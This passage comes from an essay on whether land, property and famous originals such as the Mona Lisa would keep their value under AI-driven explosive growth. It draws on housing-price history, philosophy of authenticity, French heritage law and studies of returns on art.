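where r is the interest rate, including a premium for risk. At r = 7 percent and g = 2 percent, land is worth 20 years' rent. If explosive growth raises r to 17 percent and rents grow by 12 percent, it is still worth 20 years' rent. A bond's payments don't grow, so the same rise in interest rates would ruin it. But land whose rent went on growing at only 2 percent would fall to less than 7 years' rent, a loss of two thirds before any tenant had left.

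### Land prices since 1870

History gives some support to both sides. Katharina Knoll, Moritz Schularick and Thomas Steger assembled house prices for 14 rich countries from 1870 to 2012. After inflation, prices hardly changed until the middle of the twentieth century, then rose steeply. They roughly tripled between 1900 and the early twenty-first century, a gain of about 1 percent a year before counting rent. The researchers separated land prices from building costs and found that land accounted for about 80 percent of the increase after the Second World War.

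The long flat period is evidence that fixed supply does not guarantee a rising price. Populations and incomes grew quickly between 1870 and 1914, while the amount of land stayed the same. Knoll and colleagues attribute the flat prices to transport. Railways, trams and steamships made a great deal of distant land useful for the first time, which kept down the price of land already in use. By the second half of the twentieth century most of that distant land was within reach, and later improvements in transport added less.

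David Miles and James Sefton turned this into a rule that travel speeds have to grow about half as fast as incomes to hold land prices steady, if people want land in proportion to their incomes. The area someone can reach in half an hour grows with the square of their speed, so doubling the speed gives access to four times as much land. A tenfold rise in incomes would require travel to become about 3.2 times as fast, raising the average speed of a trip from 40 kilometres an hour to about 126. Flying taxis might reach that speed, but cars on city streets almost certainly wouldn't.

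Farmland shows how far land can fall in value relative to national income when the economy stops depending on it. Thomas Piketty estimates that British farmland was worth more than four years of national income in 1700 and is now worth less than a tenth of one year's. The acreage hardly changed, but farmers learned to grow more on each acre, ships brought grain from North America, and people spent a smaller share of their rising incomes on food. City land could fall similarly if people came to care much less about being downtown.

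### Making the desert habitable

Aschenbrenner could reply that only convenient land is scarce, and that robots can make almost any land convenient. The world has plenty of land. At the density of Paris, about 20,000 people per square kilometre, all of humanity would fit into an area the size of California. At a suburban density of 1,000 people per square kilometre, everyone would fit into the Sahara with room to spare. Robots could supply the water, cooling and roads that deserts lack, but not the company of other people.

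Engineers already make new land where it is valuable enough. Singapore has expanded by about a quarter since independence by filling in the sea, and Dubai has added beachfront by building a palm-shaped island from dredged sand. Cheap robot labour would make such projects far more common.

On his own growth assumptions, though, the surplus might not last. A desert solar farm averages about 10 watts per square metre of site, including nights. The world uses about 3.5 trillion watts of electricity, which would take 350,000 square kilometres of solar farms, or less than 4 percent of the Sahara. If electricity use grew by 30 percent a year, solar farms would fill the Sahara in about 12 years and cover all the land on Earth in about 23. Fusion or solar panels in orbit could postpone this, and more efficient machines would slow it. But land that looks worthless today could become scarce within an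 investor's lifetime, and owners of desert land would make large gains before then.

The remaining way out is to move off the planet. Korinek also notes that high land prices have encouraged land-saving inventions such as skyscrapers and may eventually lead machines to settle beyond Earth. According to Landymore, Aschenbrenner reportedly plans to save money to buy galaxies, which suggests that he expects location to keep mattering.

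### Which kinds of property are most exposed

The effects differ so much that a single forecast for real estate is not very useful.

| Type of property | What the owner depends on | Likely effect of the letter's scenario |
|---|---|---|
| City-centre offices | People doing office work together | Large losses |
| City housing | People wanting to live near one another | Uncertain, and could go either way |
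| Farmland | Demand for food, or for space | Weak, except where it suits energy |
| Energy and data-centre sites | Power and grid connections | Gains for some years, then competition |
| Rare coastal and historic places | Wealthy people's tastes | Probably the safest |

The case for holding offices is the weakest. Remote work emptied many of them even though their tenants still had employees, and AI that could do the work would replace those employees. Cheap robot labour would help owners convert some towers into flats, but many towers have floors so deep that the middle gets no daylight.

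City housing prices are harder to predict. If most people's incomes rise and they spend their free time with others, central homes could become more expensive. If the gains go to a few thousand people, most residents will have less to spend on rent, and there will be too few rich people to fill the apartments. Restrictions on building would help owners if demand rose, but they couldn't make up for a shortage of tenants.

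*Why real estate is the only investment that matters* recommends farmland and sites with valuable resources alongside prime property. The history of farmland since 1700 suggests caution. Robots could raise yields further, and even very rich people can eat only a limited amount of food. Some farmland can earn more as a solar site. American cropland rents for about $160 an acre a year on average, while solar developers often pay around $1,000. But the same forum post predicts that fusion power will make energy much cheaper, which would remove most of that premium.

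Data centres need electricity and fast network connections, and a grid connection can take years to get. In Loudoun County, Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centres, developers have paid more than $2 million an acre. Most of that price is for the connections the site already has, and robots could build power lines and lay cables elsewhere. The scarcity is therefore temporary, like the one in memory chips that Aschenbrenner's fund exploits, so an owner should plan to sell.

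Property also pays off in some futures where the letter is wrong. 东方财富网's *前 OpenAI 研究员阿申布伦纳预警“人工超级智能* (2026) notes that many commodity strategists expect overvalued technology shares to crash and investors to move their money into gold and real estate. An investor who is unsure about superintelligence might reasonably hold some property for that reason alone.

Coastal and historic places come closest to the Mona Lisa. Dredgers can add beaches but not another mile of the old shore at Malibu. Venice has already been through something like the letter's scenario. It lost its trading empire centuries ago, its large factories are on the mainland, and the population of the historic centre has dropped from about 175,000 in 1951 to under 50,000. Homes there are still among the most expensive in Italy because visitors and second-home buyers want to be in that particular city. The sea is the greatest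 physical danger to their value, and robots that could build cheap flood barriers would reduce that danger.

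## What a perfect copy of the Mona Lisa would lack

Cheap robot construction hurts the owner of an old tower because tenants will accept a new one. If art buyers were equally happy with a robot's copy of the Mona Lisa, the original would be a poor store of value. Aschenbrenner assumes they will keep paying extra for a historical artefact.

Leonardo da Vinci started the portrait around 1503, in oil on a poplar panel 77 centimetres high and 53 wide. Suppose a robot copies the layers of paint, the cracks and the slight warp in the wood so well that no expert can tell the two paintings apart by eye, and a gallery hangs them side by side.

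A perfect copy of the Mona Lisa would lack the original's history. Leonardo worked on the original panel for years, King Francis I of France acquired it, and Napoleon reportedly hung it in his bedroom. A robot that made a perfect copy in a few weeks could not give it that history. The copy's owner would see the same picture, and the original's owner has no more control over the image, because the painting is far too old for copyright and anyone may reproduce it. The price of the original therefore depends on how much buyers care about its past.

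### Goodman and Benjamin on originals

In *Languages of Art* (1968), the American philosopher Nelson Goodman asked why people can forge a painting but not a symphony. An orchestra that plays the right notes has performed Beethoven's Fifth, and any correctly spelled copy of *Hamlet* is a genuine copy of the play. Goodman called music and literature allographic arts. The score or text specifies the features that matter, so anyone can check a performance or copy against it.

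Painting has no such notation. Nobody can list which features of the Mona Lisa are essential and which a copyist may change, so whether a panel is the real one depends only on its history. Goodman called arts of this kind autographic. An autographic work can have several originals. Every impression Rembrandt pulled from one of his etching plates is genuine, but a print from a photographic copy of the plate is not.

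Goodman's distinction helps explain why *Hamlet* is free online. But a complete First Folio, the 1623 edition of Shakespeare's plays, sold for almost $10 million in 2020. The buyer could have read every word for free, but paid for an old object with a history. The sale supports Aschenbrenner's reason for expecting famous paintings to stay expensive.

Goodman also thought that a forgery matters even to someone who can't see the difference, because knowing that one of two pictures is a fake changes how people look at them, and they may learn to see a difference later. In 1937 a leading expert accepted *The Disciples at Emmaus*, by the forger Han van Meegeren, as a Vermeer. Jarrett (2012) recounts in *The psychology behind the appeal of original artwork* that its value plummeted overnight once the truth came out. Now that people have seen other Van Meegerens, the picture doesn't look much like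 a Vermeer. Goodman's argument doesn't work for a perfect copy, though, because there is no difference to learn to see. His definition still applies, since Leonardo painted only one of the two panels.

The German critic Walter Benjamin put more weight on history. His 1930s essay *The Work of Art in the Age of Mechanical Reproduction* argued that even the best reproduction lacks the original's existence in one particular place over time. The original has aged and changed hands, and its authority as evidence of the past depends on that history. He called this missing quality the work's "aura." Philosophers such as Thomas now use the word for the value of genuine objects in general, which differs somewhat from Benjamin's meaning.

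Walter Benjamin expected mass reproduction to weaken the aura of art, and he partly welcomed this. Reproduction seems to have strengthened the Mona Lisa's aura instead. Millions of people have seen the painting on posters and mugs, and many go to Paris to see the original.

A copy can have advantages over an original. French troops took Veronese's *Wedding at Cana* from a Venetian monastery in 1797, and it now hangs opposite the Mona Lisa in the Louvre. In 2007 the workshop Factum Arte installed a full-size facsimile in the monastery dining hall it was painted for. Bruno Latour and Adam Lowe argued that some of the aura had moved to the copy, because visitors to Venice see it in the right light and at the right height. Lowe has an interest in this claim because he founded the workshop, but the argument is reasonable. A museum visitor might well prefer the copy, but a collector would still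 pay far more for the original.

### Is the preference only snobbery?

The writer Arthur Koestler described a friend who had hung a Picasso drawing by her staircase, thinking it was a reproduction. When she learned it was an original, she moved it to a more prominent place. The drawing looked the same, and Koestler considered her behaviour snobbery.

The legal scholar Adler (2023) is just as sceptical about the art market as a whole. She argues that the market depends on a norm of authenticity that is often arbitrary and "ultimately a mutually agreed upon fiction". Some contemporary art fits this description very well. Sol LeWitt sold wall drawings as instructions with a certificate, and an owner can paint over the drawing and have it remade elsewhere. In 2012 a collector sued a Chicago gallery for losing one of these certificates, arguing that the work was now worthless.

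A price based on convention can last. Banknotes have kept some value for centuries only because other people accept them. Snobbish buyers would support the Mona Lisa's price just as well as sincere ones, as long as new snobbish buyers kept appearing.

But conventions can end quickly. Adler compares art with non-fungible tokens, or NFTs, which are unique digital certificates for images that anyone can copy. In 2021 a buyer paid $2.9 million for an NFT of the first post on Twitter. When he tried to sell it a year later, the highest early bid was about $280, even though nobody doubted that the token was genuine.

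Like natural pearls, which cultured pearls displaced, diamonds are a warning, though a less extreme one. Laboratories now grow chemically identical stones, and the price of ordinary mined diamonds has dropped sharply since 2022. But mined diamonds are much alike, and few buyers know or care about the history of theirs, whereas people can recount the Mona Lisa's.

The preference for originals also seems to exist outside the art market, even among children who know nothing about auction prices. Bruce Hood and Paul Bloom showed young children a machine that appeared to make perfect copies. Most children who slept with a favourite toy wanted the original back, and a few refused to let the machine copy it at all. Six-year-olds also valued an object that had supposedly belonged to Queen Elizabeth II more than its duplicate.

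Such feelings may involve magical thinking, as if something of the previous owner had rubbed off on the object. *The Vanity of Small Differences* argues that they still don't clearly lead people to misjudge art. Someone who refuses to swap a grandmother's ring for an identical one isn't wrong about what either ring is made of.

At Ise in Japan, builders replace the main shrine every twenty years with a new one of the same design, and worshippers don't regard it as a mere copy. If the rich people of the future thought about paintings this way, Leonardo's original panel would matter less.

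### The experiments of Newman and Bloom

In *Art and authenticity* (2012), George Newman and Paul Bloom tested two explanations for the preference for originals. The first, performance, is that people value an original as the result of a creative act. The second, contagion, is that people feel an object takes on something of the person who touched it. Their five experiments all used hypothetical scenarios.

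In one of them, 180 people estimated the value of two paintings of the same covered bridge. The researchers told half of them that two artists had happened to paint the same scene, and the other half that one artist had copied the other. Everyone was told that only one of each painting existed. Jarrett reports that people who thought the resemblance was a coincidence gave the two paintings similar values, while those who thought one was a copy valued it especially low and the original especially high.

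Scarcity alone can't explain that result, because each picture was equally scarce in both groups. The difference came from the story of how the artists had made the pictures. A robot copying the Mona Lisa would be in the second artist's position, or a worse one.

The last experiment tested contagion with 256 people. Some read about a sculptor making a bronze, and others about a craftsman making furniture. The maker worked either mainly by hand or mainly with machinery. People valued the sculpture much more highly when it was made mainly by hand, but the method made far less difference to the value of the furniture. The effect was stronger when the sculptor made only one copy.

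Newman later worked with Daniel Bartels and Rosanna Smith on whether people treat a duplicate as a continuation of an original that has been destroyed. Hyperallergic's *Why Artworks Are Like People* describes a small first study with 37 students. They read that someone had made an artwork or a tool, that there was an exact duplicate of it, and that the first object was destroyed. The students were less willing to see the duplicate as a continuation of the original for an artwork than for a tool, though they were more willing if the artist had made the duplicate himself.

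In a second study, 303 adults considered a painting called "Dawn" and a duplicate of it. According to Pacific Standard's *Why Original Artworks Move Us More Than Reproductions*, they rejected the duplicate more often if the artist had personally painted the original. Some explained that he had poured his heart and soul into the original. Newman stressed that the results concern what people think makes originals valuable, which may differ from what does make them valuable.

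In a brain-scanning study at Oxford, people looked at Rembrandts and imitations while researchers told them which were genuine, sometimes falsely. Matthes (2012), in *The Value of Authenticity and Irreplaceability*, notes that their brains responded to the label, whether or not the picture was a Rembrandt. So a perfect copy of the Mona Lisa would probably move visitors just as much if the museum told them it was the original, which means the owner of the original depends on people believing the label.

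None of this shows how much a billionaire would pay. The participants spent no money, and most judged works by people they had never heard of. But an auction needs only two determined bidders, so the average person's taste matters less than whether a few very rich people share the feeling.

### Human art and AI art

Several studies have tested whether people value a new picture less when they think a machine made it. Lucas Bellaiche and colleagues (2023) showed people AI-generated images, each randomly labelled as made by a human or an AI. People rated the images with human labels higher for beauty, liking, profundity and worth, with the largest gaps for profundity and worth. Blaine Horton, Michael White and Sheena Iyengar (2023) ran six experiments with almost 3,000 people. Participants valued art with an AI label less even when they said they couldn't tell it from human work.

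The reason is less certain. *The Mind in the Object*, published in 2015, compared handmade objects with machine-made ones, and objects designed by a person with those designed by software. A human maker added value to objects that expressed something, but not to objects that were only useful or attractive. Scarcity, touch and creative performance did not explain the effect. This conflicts with Newman and Bloom's account. People may value an object more when they believe a human mind controlled what it expresses.

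That explanation is a weaker reason to prefer the original Mona Lisa, because a robot's faithful copy adds nothing and so also expresses what Leonardo had in mind. His touch and performance are much clearer reasons. The AI studies also compared new pictures with one another, so their results apply more to living artists than to Old Masters.

Buyers do sometimes pay a lot for machine-made art. In 2024 a portrait of the computing pioneer Alan Turing by a humanoid robot called Ai-Da sold for about $1.1 million at Sotheby's, several times its estimate. The sale was a novelty, and the buyer may have been paying for an early example of robot art. If so, this buyer too was paying for a historical artefact, which later robot portraits won't be once there are thousands of them.

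### How a theft made the painting famous

The Mona Lisa has not always been the world's most famous painting. Around 1850 the Louvre valued it at about 90,000 francs and its most expensive Raphael at 600,000. Writers such as Walter Pater then made it a favourite of educated people, but the general public was less interested.

On 21 August 1911 Vincenzo Peruggia, an Italian workman who had helped make protective glass cases for the Louvre, took the painting off the wall and walked out with it. The museum didn't notice until the next day. Newspapers around the world printed pictures of the painting, and the police questioned Picasso and jailed the poet Guillaume Apollinaire for several days. Crowds queued to look at the empty space on the wall. Peruggia kept the panel in his Paris lodgings for more than two years, until he offered it to a dealer in Florence, who alerted the authorities.

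The theft wasn't the only cause of the painting's fame; its 1963 tour of the United States drew well over a million visitors. But the theft shows how much of the demand came from accidents after Leonardo's death. A robot can't copy those accidents, which helps the original. However, public attention once moved from Raphael to Leonardo and could move again, and a buyer who holds for fifty years takes that risk.

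### Copies with histories of their own

The Prado in Madrid has owned a very close copy of the Mona Lisa since 1819 but long considered it unimportant, partly because someone had painted the background black. Conservators removed the black paint in 2012 and found the landscape from Leonardo's original underneath. Infrared images showed that the copyist had made many of the same corrections as Leonardo, so the two probably worked side by side.

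The Prado's copy of the Mona Lisa is as old as the Louvre's original and comes from Leonardo's workshop. Its colours are brighter because it has less darkened varnish, and in some ways it is a better guide to what the sitter looked like. Leonardo may even have handled it. Yet because someone else painted it, it draws a much smaller crowd than the original does in Paris.

Another copy shows how publicity can add to a price. Raymond Hekking, a French antique dealer, bought an early seventeenth-century Mona Lisa in the 1950s for about £3. He spent years telling journalists that it was the real one and that the Louvre had got back a copy after the theft. Experts didn't believe him. In June 2021 Christie's sold his picture in Paris for €2.9 million, nearly ten times its high estimate. That November another copy of about the same age sold in Paris for €210,000. The two differed in quality, but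 Hekking's was also known for his claims about it.

Even at €2.9 million, the Hekking version cost less than 1 percent of what a buyer had paid four years earlier for a painting that might be by Leonardo.

### Salvator Mundi

*Salvator Mundi*, a painting of Christ holding a crystal globe, sold for much more in 2017 than in 2005, mostly because it had been attributed to Leonardo. Restorers had also cleaned and repaired the panel between the two sales.

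| Year | What the seller called it | Price |
|---|---|---|
| 1958 | A work by Leonardo's pupil Boltraffio | £45 |
| 2005 | A copy after Leonardo | $1,175 |
| 2013 | Leonardo | $127.5 million |
| 2017 | Leonardo | $450.3 million |

Specialists still disagree about how much of the Salvator Mundi Leonardo painted. The National Gallery in London showed it as a Leonardo in 2011, while other scholars attribute most of the work to assistants. A 2021 Prado catalogue excluded it from the paintings accepted as Leonardo's own.

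Let p be the probability that buyers give to the attribution, V the price of a certain Leonardo and W the price of a workshop picture. A buyer who cares only about the average outcome will pay

P = p · V + (1 − p) · W

If V is $500 million, W is $5 million and p is 90 percent, the price is about $450 million. If p drops to 50 percent, the price falls to about $250 million, even though the painting itself hasn't changed. Each percentage point of confidence adds almost $5 million to the price.

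One expert's opinion can cause such a loss. In 1920 the dealer Joseph Duveen told a reporter that a Kansas City couple's supposed Leonardo was a copy. A planned sale collapsed, and the wife, Andrée Hahn, sued him. The jury couldn't agree, and Duveen settled for $60,000. The picture sold for $1.5 million in 2010 as the work of a follower of Leonardo.

### When no test can find the original

*Are You Faux Real* (Amineddoleh, 2016) compares authenticity to a three-legged stool. The legs are usually expert judgment, scientific tests and provenance, the documented history of who made and owned an object. If a copy looked perfect, experts could not tell it from the original by eye. Laboratories could still date the wood and analyse the pigments, so a robot making the copy would need materials of the right age, perhaps from a minor sixteenth-century painting. Even if the copy passed every test,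 it would still lack the original's provenance.

A perfect copy changes little as long as everyone knows which panel has been in the Louvre all along. But if someone mixes them up and the records don't show which is which, each has a 50 percent chance of being Leonardo's. If a copy is worth nothing, the same formula makes each panel worth half as much as a known original. A buyer could still be sure of getting the Leonardo by buying both. With 99 copies in the mix, each panel is worth 1 percent of V. Robots could always make more, so without its provenance the Mona Lisa would in effect become a reproducible good.

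After the Mona Lisa was stolen in 1911, nobody at the Louvre knew where it was for more than two years. When it reappeared, experts checked the museum's marks on the back and compared the cracks with old photographs. Those checks were convincing because no forger in 1913 could copy thousands of tiny cracks. If someone could have made a perfect copy, Hekking's theory would be much harder to refute. A 1932 magazine story claimed that a swindler had ordered the theft so that he could sell several forgeries as the missing original, but there is little evidence that the swindler existed.

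Forgers can fake provenance too. From the 1980s to the mid-1990s, the English fraudster John Drewe sold forgeries by John Myatt and planted false documents about them in archives, including the Tate's. Forgers using AI could produce far more false letters and photographs than Drewe did, but they would have trouble replacing the millions of old newspapers, prints and books in libraries all over the world that already record the Mona Lisa's history.

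Cheap forgery would therefore hurt newly discovered works most. The ownership record of *Salvator Mundi* has a gap between 1763 and 1900. If a painting with a similar gap were discovered in 2035, buyers might be too suspicious to pay a Leonardo price for it. Works that have hung in public for centuries would gain by comparison, and few are for sale.

### Why France can't simply sell it

In November 2026, a writer for the French citizen-journalism site AgoraVox imagined President Macron selling the Mona Lisa to pay for repairs to the Louvre. *La Joconde peut-elle être vendue ?* (2026) puts the cost of the renovation at €1.15 billion, including a new underground space for the painting. Higher ticket prices should cover most of it, and the United Arab Emirates is to contribute €300 million, leaving a shortfall of €360 million. The writer calls a sale extravagant and doubts that Macron could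 carry it out.

French law supports the writer. Under the *Code du patrimoine* (2011), France's heritage code, museum collections that belong to a public body are part of the public domain and therefore inalienable, meaning the owner may not sell them. The Sénat's *L'aliénation des collections publiques* traces the principle to the monarchy before the Revolution and notes that a 2002 law confirmed it for museums. The state may give a work free of charge to another public body, so the painting could in theory go to a city museum in Lyon, but not to a private investor.

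Before selling the painting, the state would have to remove it from the public domain, according to a ministerial answer to the Assemblée nationale. The 2011 code allows this only if a national scientific commission agrees. The Ministère de la Culture describes the procedure as strictly limited, and officials generally reserve it for objects that no longer matter to the public.

Vie publique's *Réflexion sur la possibilité pour les opérateurs publics d’aliéner des œuvres* points out that public collections are also imprescriptible, which means nobody can gain ownership of a work by possessing it for long enough. If Peruggia had found a buyer in 1913, that buyer's heirs would still have to give the painting back.

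But Parliament can make exceptions. In December 2020 it passed a law that let France return 26 objects to Benin and a sword to Senegal. In 1887 the Third Republic auctioned most of the French crown jewels, partly to discourage royalists, and the Louvre later bought some of them back at great expense. Parliament could therefore pass a law allowing the sale of the Mona Lisa, though a government that tried to sell it would probably fall.

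All this makes the painting a strange example of an asset. A store of value is useful because its owner can eventually exchange it for other things, but France can't sell the Mona Lisa, and a bank wouldn't accept it as security for a loan because the bank couldn't seize it. The Louvre earns money from the painting through ticket sales, but a buyer who kept it in a vault wouldn't. The painting also has no market price to compare with that of gold or land, only guesses and an insurance valuation from 1962.

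A private sale might also damage the fame and secure provenance that the buyer was paying for. The painting owes much of its fame to hanging where millions of people can see it, and its provenance is secure because a public museum has guarded it in full view. In a private vault, its fame would slowly fade, and later buyers would have to trust the owner's word that nobody had swapped it. *Salvator Mundi*, for example, has not appeared in public since the 2017 auction.

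An investor who took the letter literally would have to look for another painting by Leonardo. Fewer than twenty surviving paintings are widely accepted as his, and museums own nearly all of them. Apart from *Salvator Mundi*, the main privately owned candidates are two versions of the *Madonna of the Yarnwinder*, and scholars disagree about how much of each he painted.

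## Art as a long-term investment

A fixed supply protects the owners of Leonardos from new production, but it doesn't make prices rise. A painting pays no rent, interest or dividends, so the owner makes money only if it later sells for more. Meanwhile, the owner has to insure, store and maintain it.

If other investments of similar risk return r a year, and keeping the painting costs a share h of its value, the price has to grow each year by

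r + h

for the owner to do equally well. Suppose shares return 6 percent after inflation and upkeep costs 0.5 percent. A painting bought for $10 million must then be worth about $66 million in today's money after 30 years. If explosive growth lifted real interest rates to 17 percent, the price would have to more than double every five years.

Many owners will accept a lower financial return from a painting because it also gives them pleasure and prestige. This counts against Aschenbrenner's ranking, because the people who most want a famous picture may bid its price so high that a purely financial buyer would do better elsewhere. The Mona Lisa is also widely known to be unique, so any price would already reflect that. A buyer would earn an unusually high return only if demand grew faster than rival bidders expected.

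### What paintings have returned

One of the two main ways economists measure art returns is the repeat-sales study, which compares the prices of paintings that sold at least twice. The American economist William Baumol used this method in 1986 on about 650 paintings that changed hands between 1650 and 1960, with more than twenty years between sales. He found an average real return of 0.55 percent a year, according to *Prices and Returns on Paintings* (Chanel, Gerard-Varet and Ginsburgh, 1994). Bonds returned about 2 percent over the same period, and Baumol attributed the difference to the pleasure of owning art.

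A hedonic study also uses paintings that sold only once. It estimates how much the price depends on characteristics such as the artist, size and medium, and treats the remaining change in prices as the movement of the market. *Buying Beauty* (Renneboog and Spaenjers, 2013) applied this method to more than a million auction sales and found a real return of 3.97 percent a year from 1957 to 2007. Corporate bonds had a similar return with much less risk.

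The most favourable of the well-known estimates comes from Mei and Moses (2001), in *Art as an Investment and the Underperformance of Masterpieces*. They searched the catalogues of Sotheby's and Christie's from 1950 to 2000 for paintings whose provenance listed an earlier public sale, then looked up the earlier price. This gave them 4,896 pairs of prices, on average 28 years apart. From 1950 to 1999 art returned 8.2 percent a year after inflation, compared with 8.9 percent for the S&P 500 and 1.9 percent for US government bonds. NYU Stern gives their estimate for 1875 to 2000 as 4.9 percent. Mei and Moses suggest treating their averages as an upper bound, partly because a painting entered their data only if a leading auction house was still selling it after 1950.

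The choice of period explains much of the disagreement. Renneboog's *Investing in art*, which uses nearly three million auction records, puts the real return from 1957 to 2016 at 2.49 percent a year. The earlier estimate of 3.97 percent used data ending in 2007, at the top of a boom. Before inflation, paintings gained about 11 percent a year from 1958 to 1986 but only 1.26 percent a year from 1987 to 2016, which was less than inflation.

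Art prices have sometimes stayed low for much longer. Goetzmann, Renneboog and Spaenjers (2011), in *Art and Money*, built an index of art prices from British auctions and found that prices did not regain their 1913 level, after inflation, until 1968. Someone who bought a typical collection just before the First World War and held it for half a century lost money after inflation, even though the supply of Old Masters was fixed.

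Averages of yearly returns can also overstate the growth of a volatile asset. An investor who loses 50 percent and then gains 50 percent has an average return of zero but has lost a quarter of the money. In *Art in Times of Crisis*, David, Li and colleagues report an average real return of 3.6 percent a year for British art over the past century, with a standard deviation of 20.1 percentage points. Compound growth is lower than the average by roughly half the variance, which leaves about 1.6 percent a year. Over fifty years, that multiplies the owner's money by 2.2, compared with 5.9 at 3.6 percent.

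### Paintings that stay on the wall

Auction records leave out paintings that nobody sells. Suppose ten collectors each pay $100,000 for a painting. Five of the paintings double in value and five fall by half. If only the owners of the paintings that doubled sell, the records show a gain of 100 percent, although the ten paintings together have gained only 25 percent.

*Does it Pay to Invest in Art?* (Korteweg, Kräussl and Verwijmeren, 2016) estimated the size of this bias using 32,928 paintings that sold repeatedly between 1960 and 2013. The method estimates a value for each painting even in years when it doesn't sell, and lets the chance of a sale depend on how far the value has moved since its last sale. The correction lowered the average return before inflation from 8.7 to 6.3 percent a year. Inflation averaged about 4 percent, so the corrected real return was a little over 2 percent.

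Small yearly differences add up. In an earlier draft with a smaller sample, Korteweg and colleagues (2013) found that an index starting at 100 in 1972 reached about 4,300 by 2010 without the correction and 1,000 to 1,300 with it. They concluded that an investor who wanted a broad, passive mix of assets should hold no art.

The economist John Maynard Keynes's art collection avoids this problem because King's College, Cambridge, which inherited it, has kept it together. According to CXO Advisory, a study of the collection found a real return of 4.7 percent a year up to 2013, close to that of shares. Over the last half century of that period, the return was 4.2 percent, 1.8 points below shares. Keynes was good at finding bargains, such as a small Cézanne he bought in Paris in 1918 while German guns were shelling the city, and the collection's best decades came soon after he bought the pictures.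 His ten most expensive purchases account for 80 percent of what he spent, so one or two different choices could have changed the result a lot.

None of these returns accounts for the full cost of owning art. Renneboog puts the auction houses' charges for buying and then selling a picture at about 25 to 35 percent of the hammer price. A 30 percent charge is equivalent to losing more than 5 percent a year if the owner sells after five years, but only about 0.5 percent a year over fifty, so Aschenbrenner is right that it makes more sense to keep art than to trade it.

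### Whether the most famous works do better

Mei and Moses tested art dealers' common advice to buy the best work one can afford. They found that the most expensive paintings, which they treated as masterpieces, did worse than the rest of the market. For American paintings, a 10 percent higher purchase price was associated with an annual return about 0.1 percentage points lower. On that estimate, a painting that cost twice as much would return about 0.7 points less a year.

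Mei and Moses suspected that buyers were overpaying at auction. To check, they took 494 cases in which a painting had sold three times. If its price had outperformed the market between the first and second sales, they counted the difference as an overpayment by the second buyer. Those buyers tended to earn less when they resold. After Mei and Moses allowed for this, masterpieces no longer did significantly worse.

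Other studies reach the opposite result. Renneboog and Spaenjers found larger gains in the more expensive price brackets, and Korteweg and colleagues found that the hundred artists with the highest total sales beat every style of painting they examined. Both sets of findings can be true, because the top end of the market can rise faster than the rest while the winner of a bidding war still overpays. Old Masters gained less than the other styles, which is less encouraging for someone who wants to buy a Leonardo.

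The Mona Lisa would be an extreme test of overbidding. If it were ever sold, every potential buyer would have heard the case for it, and the buyer most optimistic about its future would probably win. Aschenbrenner's argument would then have raised the price for the people who believed it.

### What the Mona Lisa would have to fetch

Insurers valued the Mona Lisa at $100 million in 1962, before its tour of the United States. The French authorities spent money on security instead of paying the premium. US consumer prices have risen roughly elevenfold since then, so the painting would have to be worth about $1.1 billion today to have kept pace with inflation.

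Matching other investments would take much more:

| What the painting would have to match since 1962 | Price needed in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| US inflation | $1.1 billion |
| The average painting, at 2.49% a year after inflation | $5.3 billion |
| Gold, which was then $35 an ounce | $10.6 billion |
| US shares, with dividends reinvested | $62 billion |

The last row assumes a real return of 6.5 percent a year for 64 years, which is close to what American shares earned before tax. Renneboog gives 7.84 percent for the S&P 500 since 1957, but that figure seems to be a simple average of yearly returns. Using it would raise the required price from $62 billion to $138 billion. Adding 0.5 percent a year to the 6.5 percent for insurance and upkeep would raise the price to about $84 billion.

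The highest known price for a work of art is the $450.3 million paid for *Salvator Mundi*, so the Mona Lisa would have to sell for almost 140 times that to match the return on shares. Art Basel and the bank UBS estimate that dealers and auction houses worldwide sold about $57.5 billion of art in 2024.

The 1962 valuation may have been much too high, in which case this comparison understates the painting's return. The record auction price at the time was $2.3 million, for a Rembrandt that the Metropolitan Museum bought in 1961. In 1967 the National Gallery of Art in Washington paid about $5 million for Leonardo's *Ginevra de' Benci*. If the Mona Lisa was worth $20 million in 1962, it would need to sell for only about $12 billion now to match shares.

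*Ginevra* gives a more favourable comparison. *Salvator Mundi* sold for about 90 times the price paid for *Ginevra* fifty years earlier, while American shares with dividends reinvested grew a little more than a hundredfold. The 90-fold increase is impressive for an asset that produces no income, but the two prices are for different pictures, and the second came from an auction with at least two very determined bidders.

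### Who would bid

The winner of an auction pays only slightly more than the second-highest bidder is willing to pay. Suppose one person has $1 trillion, another has $200 billion, and each would spend up to 5 percent of their fortune on the Mona Lisa. The first would pay up to $50 billion, but wins the painting for just over $10 billion because the second stops bidding there. The price would double if the second person's fortune doubled, but would hardly change if the first person's did.

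Greater concentration of wealth therefore helps the owner of a painting only up to a point. A few dozen people with trillions each would be ideal. If a single person or company owned nearly everything, no rival could bid against them.

Historical evidence supports a link between top incomes and art prices, but the evidence is weaker for recent decades. Using British data from 1908 to 2005, Goetzmann and colleagues found that art prices rose by about 10 percent when the share of income going to the top 0.1 percent of earners rose by one percentage point. Taken literally, this estimate implies that a ten-point rise in that share would multiply art prices by about 2.6. Over twenty years, that would add roughly 5 percentage points a year to the return, enough to turn a mediocre investment into a very good one.

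However, the effect of inequality on art prices came mostly from the early twentieth century, when the richest people's share of income in Britain was falling. Goetzmann and colleagues could not confirm it for the years after 1945, perhaps because foreign buyers had become more important. Art prices still moved with the total income of top earners over the long run, including after the war. They had no such reliable connection to total personal income or the size of the economy, so growth that went mainly to ordinary households might do little to raise the price of paintings.

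They also found that when British share prices rose by 10 percent, art prices were about 2 percent higher the following year. Art is therefore poor protection against a stock market crash that ruins art buyers. If investors in AI companies lost most of their money, some would stop bidding for art and others would need to sell theirs.

Recent art sales don't yet show much effect from AI fortunes. Worldwide sales fell by 12 percent in 2024, leaving them well below the $67 billion of 2018, while shares in AI companies were soaring. The top of the market then recovered sharply. New York's main auctions in November 2025 brought in about $2.2 billion, up from about $1.3 billion a year earlier. They included Gustav Klimt's *Portrait of Elisabeth Lederer*, which sold for $236.4 million, the second-highest auction price ever. Not Boring reports rumours that the buyer was the Saudi crown prince or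 Abu Dhabi, so oil money may have paid for it.

### Goods that others can't have

The economist Fred Hirsch introduced the term "positional goods" in 1976 for things whose value depends partly on other people not having them. Economic growth can make most goods plentiful, but it can't give everyone the best seat in the theatre or let everyone own the Mona Lisa.

Goetzmann and colleagues see their long-run results as support for the American economist Thorstein Veblen, who argued that the rich use expensive objects to compete for social standing. That demand might well survive superintelligence, because cheap robots could give a billionaire a better house and a longer life but not higher standing than other billionaires with the same robots.

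A simple calculation shows when this would be enough to make a painting a good investment. Suppose spending on famous art grows at the same rate g as consumption per person, so the price does too. The Ramsey rule puts the real interest rate at ρ + θg, so a painting beats safe short-term lending if

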